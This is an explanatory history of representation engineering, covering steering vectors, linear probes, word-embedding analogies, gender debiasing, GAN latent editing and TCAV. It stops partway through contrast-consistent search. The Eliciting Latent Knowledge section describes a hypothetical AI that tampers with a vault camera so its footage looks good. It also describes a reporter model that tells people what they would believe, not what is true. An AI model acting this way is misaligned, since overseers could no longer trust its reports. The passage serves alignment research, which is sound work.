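# Representation Engineering: Where It Came From and How It Developed

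## What activations are and what it means to read or change them

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for finding how a neural network encodes a concept in its internal activity, and for using that knowledge to monitor the network or change what it does. The concept may be a topic such as weddings, a mood, a trait such as honesty, or a habit such as refusing dangerous requests. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The name dates from October 2023, when Zou, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit) and several universities published *Representation Engineering*. They proposed studying networks mainly through their representations, the patterns of activity that stand for concepts, rather than through single neurons and their connections.

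Researchers define the field differently. Zou and colleagues include both reading a concept and controlling it. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, reserve the term for techniques that manipulate representations to control behaviour, which excludes pure monitoring. Many people also use "activation engineering" or "activation steering" for much the same thing. Zou and colleagues' broader definition suits the history better, because the same vector is often used for both reading and control.

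### From text to vectors

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the token "cat" as an example. A tokeniser turns "cat" into an identification number, say 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through the model's layers without changing length. The final step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, perhaps "sleeps", adds it to the text and repeats the process.

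Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, and each layer does two things to these vectors. Its attention part carries information from one token's vector to another's, so that the vector for "bank" comes out differently in a sentence about a river and in one about a loan. Its second part, a small network that researchers call a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

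$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after attention has added its part but before the MLP has.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's first vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in early steering work, has 1,600.

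An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token of the input. Researchers identify an activation by its layer, the part of the layer, and the token's position. For example, a ten-token prompt produces ten residual-stream activations at each layer of GPT-2-XL, each 1,600 numbers long. Reading activations means copying these numbers while the model runs. Changing them means passing different numbers to the next layer. A researcher can do this by adding a vector to the residual stream, which is also how each layer contributes its output.

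### Concepts as directions

An activation made up of 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a map and three give a point in a room. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but subtraction, distance and angle follow the same rules there. Subtracting one activation from another gives an arrow between the two points, with a length and a direction.

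Elhage and colleagues explain why we shouldn't expect each of the 1,600 numbers in the residual stream to have its own meaning, such as sentiment or French. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so the 37th number has no special status. Single neurons in the hidden part of the MLPs do have a special status, but researchers keep finding neurons there that respond to several unrelated concepts. It is therefore more natural to look for concepts in directions, which draw on all the numbers at once.

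The usual way to find a concept's direction starts from a contrast pair, two inputs that are alike except for that concept. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used just the words "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each, recorded the activations at the same layer and subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". This cancels whatever the two inputs have in common and leaves a vector that points from hate towards love. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) similarly defines a concept as the offset between representations that differ in only one respect, so that "men" minus "women" is close to "king" minus "queen".

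One pair also carries every accidental difference between its two members. With more examples one can take averages, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the now common recipe, the difference in means. With $n$ inputs $x_i^+$ that show the concept and $m$ inputs $x_j^-$ that lack it,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x_j^-)$$

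Averaging cancels out incidental differences between individual inputs, but not a difference that holds consistently between the two sets. If every input in the first set is a question and every input in the second is a statement, the vector will point partly towards questions, and the calculation alone won't show this.

A linear probe is another way to find a direction. It is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is true. Training finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for activations $h$ with the property and negative for the others. The weights have as many entries as the activation, so they are themselves a direction. The probe is kept simple because a large classifier might work out the answer itself, while a linear one can do little more than detect what the activation already holds in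 accessible form.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that a concept has a direction in activation space, an unproven idea called the linear representation hypothesis. According to Barez and colleagues, a concept corresponds to a direction if adding or subtracting that direction changes the model's behaviour to match, and if an activation's extent along it approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis has a weak version, in which this holds for some concepts, and a strong version, in which it holds for all concepts and any activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions.

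The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all concepts are represented linearly, looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which two language models arrange in a circle. Moving in a single direction therefore doesn't make a day steadily more like Tuesday. The weak version, that some concepts are represented linearly, survives. Lee and colleagues complain that it is too hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any failure by saying that the concept isn't one of the linear ones. They would prefer each claim to be about one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of test data.

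In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the state of the board from a small network that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes that classified stones as black or white were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99 per cent at the fourth of the network's seven layers. The network did store the board linearly, but the first probes' low accuracy could have been mistaken for evidence that it did not. Frequency also seems to affect whether information takes a linear form. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that relations between things that often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, tend to be linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, tend not to be.

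*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why networks represent information along straight lines. Using a simplified mathematical model of text prediction, it derives that the training goal of predicting the next token, combined with a built-in bias of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights), favours linear directions. Experiments on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, confirmed some of the predictions. Lee and colleagues point out that the derivation covers only the final layer, whereas experimenters mostly find the cleanest directions and the strongest steering in the middle layers.

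The linear representation hypothesis may not be a single hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That is enough for practical purposes, because someone who wants to steer one model away from one behaviour needs only a direction that works well enough there, and can test whether it does.

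### Scoring, adding and removing

Most of what follows uses three operations on an activation $h$ and a direction $v$. To show the arithmetic in two dimensions, let $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one.

To score an activation, take the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results:

$$s = h \cdot v = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_d v_d$$

In the toy case this gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, the distance that $h$ reaches along $v$. A vector used this way is called a reading vector. The score means little on its own, because a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the concept is absent. A monitor therefore needs a threshold, which has to be chosen using examples.

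To add, choose a strength $\alpha$ and shift the activation along the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the toy activation moves to (4.2, 2.6) and its score rises from 2.6 to 4.6. A negative $\alpha$ pushes it the other way. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. The push is the same for every input, even one that already expresses the concept strongly. Turner and colleagues chose the strength and layer by trial and error, typically using strengths below 15. Too strong a push degrades the generated text, and Braun reports that even a moderate push has no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

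To remove a concept, subtract exactly the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Here $\|v\|$ is the length of $v$. The toy activation becomes (1.44, −1.08), whose score is zero. This operation is a projection. Unlike addition, it depends on the input, removing a lot from an activation with a high score and nothing from one that scores zero. Repeating it in the same place has no further effect, but later layers can write the component back.

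Adding or removing one concept's direction also disturbs other concepts. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode far more concepts than they have dimensions. If that is right, many directions must overlap a little, so pushing activations along one shifts the scores of others.

Reading activations and changing them also support different conclusions. A high-scoring probe shows that a layer's activations contain some information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish these two claims and note that much of the literature conflates them. Adding or removing the direction and observing the output tests whether the network uses the information.

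### Prompting, fine-tuning and editing activations

The two ordinary ways to change what a language model does are prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, the user puts instructions or examples in the input, and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on example answers or on people's judgements of which answers are better. The change lasts until someone trains the model again or restores the old copy.

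Editing activations changes neither the prompt nor the weights. An operator can turn the edit on or off for each request and adjust its strength, and a handful of examples may be enough to make a usable vector. Someone who can reach a model only through a chat window cannot edit its activations, so the method is limited to developers and people who run openly published models.

Prompting also changes activations, but it can only produce activations that some text would produce. Turner and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that adding vectors might go further. A model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, yet assign low probability to eloquent mathematical prose because its training data contained none. Perhaps no prompt would elicit such prose, but adding vectors might activate both abilities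 at once. Their experiments did not test this; they dealt with topic, sentiment and toxicity.

The distinction between editing activations and fine-tuning can also be unclear. Researchers can train a model's weights until its activations match a chosen target, which is why Wehner and colleagues prefer the broader name "representation engineering" to "activation engineering".

### Milestones, 2013 to 2026

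- 2013: Mikolov and colleagues find that differences between word vectors carry meaning, such as the step from "king" to "queen".
- 2016: Larsen and colleagues, and separately White, steer image generation along a direction that corresponds to smiles.
- 2017: Alain and Bengio present linear probes for the intermediate layers of a network.
- 2022: Subramani and colleagues use gradient descent to find vectors that steer a language model with frozen weights.
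- December 2022: Burns and colleagues find a truth-like direction from logical consistency, without labels.
- August 2023: Turner and colleagues steer language models with the difference between two prompts.
- October 2023: Zou and colleagues give representation engineering its name.
- 2024: Arditi and colleagues trace the refusal of harmful requests to a single direction.
- February 2025: Wehner and colleagues publish the first comprehensive survey of the field for language models.
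- September 2026: Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025.

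## Directions that carry meaning in word embeddings and image models, 2013 to 2021

A decade before Zou and colleagues named representation engineering, researchers were already subtracting, averaging and adding vectors that stood for concepts. They began with word embeddings, which are tables that hold one vector for each word. A language model starts with a similar table but passes its vectors through further layers. Programs such as word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, build the table using only information about which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. One widely used word2vec table was built from Google News articles and has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases.

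### Solving analogies by subtraction

Mikolov and colleagues found that the differences between word vectors carry meaning too. They showed this with puzzles such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Their method, the vector offset, takes the step from "man" to "woman" and applies it to "king":

$$x = \text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman}$$

The program then searches the vocabulary for the word nearest to $x$, and in the famous case it returns "queen". "Nearest" usually means the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

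$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

To test the method, Mikolov and colleagues assembled 19,544 puzzles in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies, plurals and verb forms. The score is the share the program gets right. Random guessing would score almost zero because the vocabulary is so large.

A small example with invented vectors shows a problem. If king is (2.0, 0.2), man is (0.5, 0.2), woman is (0.5, 0.0) and queen is (1.6, −0.4), then king − man + woman is (2.0, 0.0). The four words compare with that point as follows.

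| Word | Vector | Distance from (2.0, 0.0) | Cosine with (2.0, 0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2.0, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.995 |
| queen | (1.6, −0.4) | 0.57 | 0.970 |
| woman | (0.5, 0.0) | 1.50 | 1.000 |
| man | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.51 | 0.928 |

By distance, the nearest word is "king" itself, because the step from "man" to "woman" is only (0.0, −0.2), while the step from "king" to "queen" is (−0.4, −0.6). By cosine, the nearest word is "woman", which is also in the question. (The two measures rank words identically once every word vector is scaled to length one, a common adjustment.) The standard procedure excludes the three words in the question as answers, and "queen" comes first only under this rule.

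### How much the analogy scores owed to the rule

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the 2013 puzzles without the rule, so the program could answer with any word. He used word2vec tables built from the same text, differing only in how many neighbouring words counted as context. The program returned the third word of the puzzle (the "king" of the example) in 93 per cent of cases and the second word ("woman") in another 5 per cent.

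He then restored the rule and compared the offset method with cruder programs. One ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word. It got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because a plural tends to lie close to its singular. Another applied the offset in reverse and got 45 per cent. Across all categories, the offset method scored 60 per cent on one of the tables, 36 points above the nearest-neighbour program, so the offset did help. It helped most on relations such as "bad" to "worst", where the cruder programs did poorly.

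A consistent offset should also work in both directions. When Linzen reversed the puzzles about American cities and their states, accuracy fell from 69 to 17 per cent. Many cities share a state, so their offsets cannot all be equal, which could explain that drop. But accuracy also fell, from 90 to 53 per cent, for well-known capitals and their countries, which pair one to one.

Linzen concedes that a person solving the puzzle would skip the given words too, but he objects to treating the score as evidence about the geometry of the table when so much of the score comes from the rule. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) lists Linzen, Schluter, and Nissim and colleagues as critics, and reports that the rule "drastically improves" scores. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the analogy score into separate terms to see why the program keeps returning the starting word. In this account, the shared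 direction exists but is too weak to bring the result closer to the right answer than to the starting word.

The rule also causes errors when an input word is the right answer, as with the plural of "sheep". Theorists have explained why analogies should form rough parallelograms in these tables, but according to *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), a thesis on the subject, the theory does not explain why the program has to exclude the input words.

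The early analogy results overstated how neatly embeddings encode relations. Some relations do have a roughly constant offset between word vectors, but a high score on the analogy puzzles was weak evidence that a relation had one.

### Removing a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove a gender direction from the Google News word vectors. Those vectors completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

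Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) did not rely on any single pair of words to define gender, because many words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while "grandmother" cannot. To test ten pairs, they asked crowd workers to list words that are female or male by definition, then sorted each listed word by which member of the pair it lay closer to. "Herself" and "himself" sorted 93 per cent of the words correctly, compared with 75 per cent for "Mary" and "John".

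Bolukbasi and colleagues combined the pairs using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. They first subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its members, so that only the difference within the pair counted. One direction accounted for most of the variation. When they repeated the analysis on ten random vectors, the share of variation declined gradually from one component to the next. Averaging the ten differences would also have given a direction, but PCA showed how well a single direction summarised all ten.

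They removed the direction with the projection described in the previous section. They subtracted the gender component from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, then rescaled the vector to length one. They called this step "neutralize". It requires a list of the words that should keep their gender, such as "mother" and "king". They drew up 218 of these by hand from dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier to extend the list to the whole table, which gave 6,449 words.

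A further step, "equalize", adjusts gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally close to both. Suppose a pair has the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.28, 0.96), where the first number is the gender component. A neutral word at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.96 to the second. Equalizing replaces 0.8 and 0.96 with their average, 0.88, and sets the gender components to equal and opposite values that keep each vector's length at one. The pair becomes (0.475, 0.88) and (−0.475, 0.88), and the neutral word now has a similarity of 0.88 to both.

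To measure the effect, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten crowd workers. A majority of the workers judged 19 per cent of the analogies stereotyped before the treatment and 6 per cent afterwards. The table's scores on three standard quality tests barely changed, going from 62.3, 54.5 and 57.0 to 62.4, 54.1 and 57.0. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?" the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". The exclusion rule affects this example too, because the program may not repeat an input word and so cannot give the obvious answer, "doctor".

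Bolukbasi and colleagues also knew that bias could survive between neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. After debiasing, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". They called this promising, though they had no good way to measure such indirect bias. Schmidt had independently proposed deleting several gender directions, one for each word pair, in 2015.

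### What survived the removal

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg found that most of the indirect bias remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words in the original embeddings and used a standard algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters, without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original gender association with 88.88 per cent accuracy, down from 98.25 per cent before debiasing.

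These figures describe the most biased words, and the bias of an average word is probably harder to detect. The classifier was also a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries and so use patterns that no single direction captures. Even so, the clustering result shows that the information was not well hidden.

The explanation is that subtracting one component out of 300 hardly changes the distances between most pairs of words. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its old association can still be inferred from these neighbors. In Gonen and Goldberg's words, the gender direction offers a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

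They found the same problem in a method by Zhao and colleagues (2018), who trained word vectors so that most gender information would collect in the last coordinate, which users could then discard. With this method, the clusters still matched gender 85.6 per cent of the time and the classifier reached 96.53 per cent accuracy. Both methods defined bias as the component along a gender direction, and both succeeded by that definition. The same caution applies to any later claim to have deleted a concept from a network, because a score of zero along one direction shows only that this direction no longer carries the concept.

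### Arithmetic on faces

Meanwhile, other researchers were trying the same arithmetic on image generators. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random vector, called the latent vector, into an image, so changing the vector changes the image. The discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. The space of possible latent vectors is called the latent space.

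Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained image generators on faces and bedrooms, then added and subtracted latent vectors as in king minus man plus woman. Results from single images were unstable, but became consistent when they averaged the latent vectors of three examples for each visual concept. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced a noisy overlap of faces. They also made a "turn" vector from averaged faces looking left and right, and adding different amounts of it to the latent vectors of new faces turned the heads.

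Another experiment in the same paper tried to remove windows from generated bedrooms by editing activations inside the network. Radford and colleagues marked 52 windows by hand in 150 generated images and trained a linear classifier on activations in a late layer to predict whether a spot was part of a window. They then switched off all 200 feature maps (each one filter's activations across the whole image) that had a positive weight in the classifier. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put doors or mirrors in their place, though image quality fell somewhat. This 2015 experiment used a probe to find a concept and then removed it while the network ran, but it removed whole feature maps rather than a single direction. As with the face arithmetic, the evidence consists of sample pictures without a success rate.

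A GAN of this kind also cannot edit a given photograph, because it has no way to find the latent vector that would produce it. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, solved this by combining a GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder turns an image into a latent vector and whose decoder turns the vector back into an image. They trained the model on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, without using its labels.

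The labels mark 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses, and Larsen and colleagues used them after training. For each attribute, they subtracted the mean latent vector of the images without it from the mean latent vector of the images with it, and called the result a visual attribute vector. Adding the vector for glasses or a fringe to a face's latent vector and decoding the sum produced an image of the face with that attribute. The added fringe matched the person's hair in colour and texture.

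Larsen and colleagues also reported that the vectors fail to separate attributes that usually occur together in the photographs, such as heavy make-up and lipstick. The vector for being a man tended to add a moustache.

### One vector for adding and for scoring

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, found that a public service for adding and removing smiles in photographs also made faces more masculine when it removed a smile. The cause was an imbalance in the CelebA dataset, where about two in five men and slightly over half of women are smiling. Because smiling faces were more often women's, the smile vector pointed partly towards women, and subtracting it shifted faces towards men.

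White corrected this by copying images until smiling and unsmiling faces were balanced between men and women, then recomputing the averages. The same method separated smiling from having an open mouth, which go together in CelebA by more than three to one. It works only for labelled attributes. White also wanted a vector to sharpen the blurry images that VAEs tend to produce, but subtracting the vector for the dataset's "blurry" label also brightened them, apparently because labellers had tended to call dark pictures blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he couldn't balance the images for it.

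Instead he made his own examples by blurring a large set of photographs with a filter. He encoded both versions and took the difference between their means. Each blurred photograph differed from its original only in blur, as in a contrast pair, and the resulting vector removed blur without the side effects.

White also used the vectors for classification. He took the dot product of a face's latent vector with the smile vector as a smile score, then classified the face by whether the score passed a threshold. Across the 40 CelebA attributes, this method averaged 86 per cent accuracy with a VAE and 84 per cent with a GAN that had an encoder, while the best of the earlier methods he compared reached 87. These averages overstate how well the method works, because a classifier that always answers "no" is nearly always right on a rare attribute such as baldness. Smiling is almost evenly split,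 and there the VAE's vector reached 87 per cent but the GAN's only 68. Still, vectors built to edit images could also classify them, and Zou and colleagues later made this combination of reading and editing central to their work, using linear artificial tomography (LAT) for the reading.

White gave a geometric reason why edits can fail. A random latent vector with 100 entries, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, almost always has a length close to 10. The midpoint of the straight line between two such vectors has a length of only about 7. Vectors that short rarely occur in training, and the decoder produces poor images from them. White recommended moving along an arc, which keeps the length steady. Adding an attribute vector also changes the length, so a large edit can likewise produce a latent vector whose length was rare in training.

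### Editing the features of a fixed network

In all these cases the researchers had trained a generator. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues, 2016) showed that the arithmetic also works inside a network that was not trained to produce images. The researchers used VGG-19, a classifier others had trained to recognise everyday objects, and kept its weights fixed.

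They reasoned that because the last layer of a classifier is linear, the layers before it must arrange images so that a flat boundary can separate the classes. If a network can tell faces with beards from faces without, then moving in a straight line through its activation space should lead from one group to the other. This is an early version of the argument behind the linear representation hypothesis.

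The method, deep feature interpolation, has four steps.

1. Pass two sets of photographs through the network, one with the attribute and one without, and record the activations at three layers.
2. Subtract the mean of the second set from the mean of the first to get the attribute vector $w$.
3. Take the activations $\phi(x)$ of the photograph to edit and move them to $\phi(x) + \alpha w$.
4. Search for a new image $z$ whose own activations come as close as possible to that point.

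The last step is necessary because VGG-19 has no decoder. The search adjusts the pixels of $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\phi(x) + \alpha w - \phi(z)\|^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

where $R$ penalises rough, speckled images and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

Upchurch and colleagues compared deep feature interpolation with Larsen and colleagues' model on 38 photographs and six changes, such as adding glasses or a moustache. They asked 136 online workers which image showed the attribute better while keeping the person recognisable, and the workers preferred deep feature interpolation by 12 to 1. The ratio was lowest for making someone look older (4.6 to 1) and highest for adding glasses (38 to 1). Few attribute-vector studies of the period include a blind comparison with human judges, so this result is stronger evidence than the sample pictures in other papers. The comparison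 covers only men, because the dataset contained too few women.

The method needs carefully chosen examples. For each photograph, Upchurch and colleagues averaged only the 100 most similar images in each set, because if the faces with the attribute were also older, the vector would add age too. The faces had to line up, since a moustache that appears in a different place in each picture disappears in the average. For the same reason, the method could not rotate objects or change their shape. Using too many examples could mix different subgroups, and in one case averaging left-facing and right-facing noses produced a nose with two tips. Too large an $\alpha$ produced unnatural faces, much as steering a language model too strongly degrades its text. The method was also slow, taking 20 seconds for a small image and five minutes for a large one.

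### Fitting a boundary between classes

A difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas a classifier learns a boundary between them. Shen and colleagues based their face editor, InterFaceGAN, on such boundaries and described it in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) and a longer version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020).

They assumed that for any yes-or-no attribute, such as smiling, a flat boundary divides the latent space into a side with the attribute and a side without. To find it, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the two groups. The attribute's direction is the boundary's normal, the arrow at right angles to it. Moving a latent vector along the normal leaves the attribute unchanged until the vector crosses the boundary, when the attribute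 flips. In one of the GANs they tested, the boundaries correctly sorted over 75 per cent of all samples. This is well above chance but leaves room for many errors, so the flat boundary is an approximation.

Shen and colleagues also proposed a geometric treatment for attributes that get mixed up. *UnGANable* (2022), a paper on defending photographs against this kind of manipulation, summarises it. If two attributes have normals $n_1$ and $n_2$, both of length one, then moving along

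$$n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\,n_2$$

changes the first attribute and leaves the score on the second alone. With $n_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $n_2 = (1, 0)$, the dot product is 0.6 and the new direction is (0, 0.8), which has no component along $n_2$. This is Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection again, but applied to the direction of the edit and not to the vectors that it edits.

Shen and colleagues corrected the direction after computing it, whereas White had corrected the examples beforehand. The projection requires no rebalancing of the data, but it does require knowing which second attribute to protect and having a boundary for it. If the normals of the two boundaries point in almost the same direction, the subtraction leaves little of the first, so the method cannot separate the attributes much.

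### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues used directions to explain why a classifier gave its answer. Earlier explanation methods, such as saliency maps, highlight the pixels that most affected the result. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that such maps can't show whether a concept such as "human" mattered. Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), can show this. For example, it can test whether an image classifier's idea of a doctor depends on the person's gender. They published it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018.

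The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that don't, and records the network's activations for both sets at some layer $\ell$. A linear probe trained to separate the two sets of activations gives a direction $v$, called the concept activation vector. The concept need not be one of the network's training labels.

The next step asks how the network's output would respond to a small push along $v$. Let $h_k$ be the function that the remaining layers compute, from the activation $a$ at layer $\ell$ to the score for class $k$. The sensitivity is

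$$S = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k(a)$ lists how fast the class score changes as each number in the activation increases. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S$ is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because $S$ is positive, a little more of the concept would raise the class score for this image.

The method combines the sensitivities of many images of the same class, because a single image is weak evidence. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of the score that averages these sensitivities. It then compares the average with the score for random images, using a t-test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The test matters because a linear classifier always returns some direction, even when the examples have nothing in common.

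Kim and colleagues reported that the vectors corresponded to their intended concepts, and they applied the method to standard image classifiers and a medical system. They suggested trying it on other kinds of data, including sequences. However, *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* presents attacks on concept-based tools, and its title describes the kind of false explanation an attacker might want. A high score therefore does not prove that the network uses the concept in any ordinary sense.

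TCAV does more than read an activation, but it does not change it. It uses the network's later layers to test whether a direction affects the output, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show. The test relies on a gradient, which describes only very small steps, so a concept might behave differently under the larger steps that steering needs.

### The operations available by 2021

By 2021 researchers had three ways to find a concept's direction from examples. Larsen and colleagues subtracted the average vector for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the leading principal component of a set of differences. The third way was to train a linear classifier and use its normal vector as the direction. Researchers could then add the direction to edit an image, score an example by its dot product with the direction, or remove the direction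 by projection. Later work on language models reused these operations with few changes. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, much as Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

Researchers began applying these directions in different kinds of models. A word embedding has no later layers, so editing a vector affects nothing else in the model. In an image generator, the decoder turns the edited vector into a picture, so anyone can see whether an added smile appears. In a language model, researchers can make an edit at any of dozens of layers, and later layers can pass the change on, amplify it or undo it. The activation for a word also depends on the text before it.

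Image researchers could also label their data more easily, because people can look at a photograph and agree that someone is smiling. It is much harder to label whether a model represents a sentence as true, since the model may have learned the mistakes of the people who wrote its training text. Subtracting averages, taking the principal component of chosen pairs and training a classifier on labels all require someone to supply examples of the concept.

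## Finding what a language model knows without asking it, 2021 to 2023

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, described a situation in which nobody can supply labelled examples because the model has information that people lack. The report gave the problem its name, which researchers often shorten to ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model relies on internally but that does not show in its output.

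### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences using a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal activity.

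One remedy is to train a second output, the "reporter", to answer questions about the vault from the predictor's internal activity. People can label easy cases, in which a weak AI tampers so clumsily that anyone would notice. But Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that would both answer every easy case correctly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and nobody can label those cases reliably. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

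Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work in the worst case, so they tested ideas by argument. One person proposed a method and another described a situation in which it would fail. They left the problem open.

### Contrast-consistent search

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) studied the question experimentally in existing language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. These models have a milder version of the problem, since a model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to repeat common misconceptions. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels for which statements are true. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and searches the activations for a direction with that property.

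The method starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question $i$, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes", $x_i^+$, and one that answers "No", $x_i^-$, without needing to know which answer is right. The language model, with its weights fixed, processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation $\phi$ at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest. To remove the other one, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No":

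$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

After this step the two sets have the same centre. Next comes a linear probe, which turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

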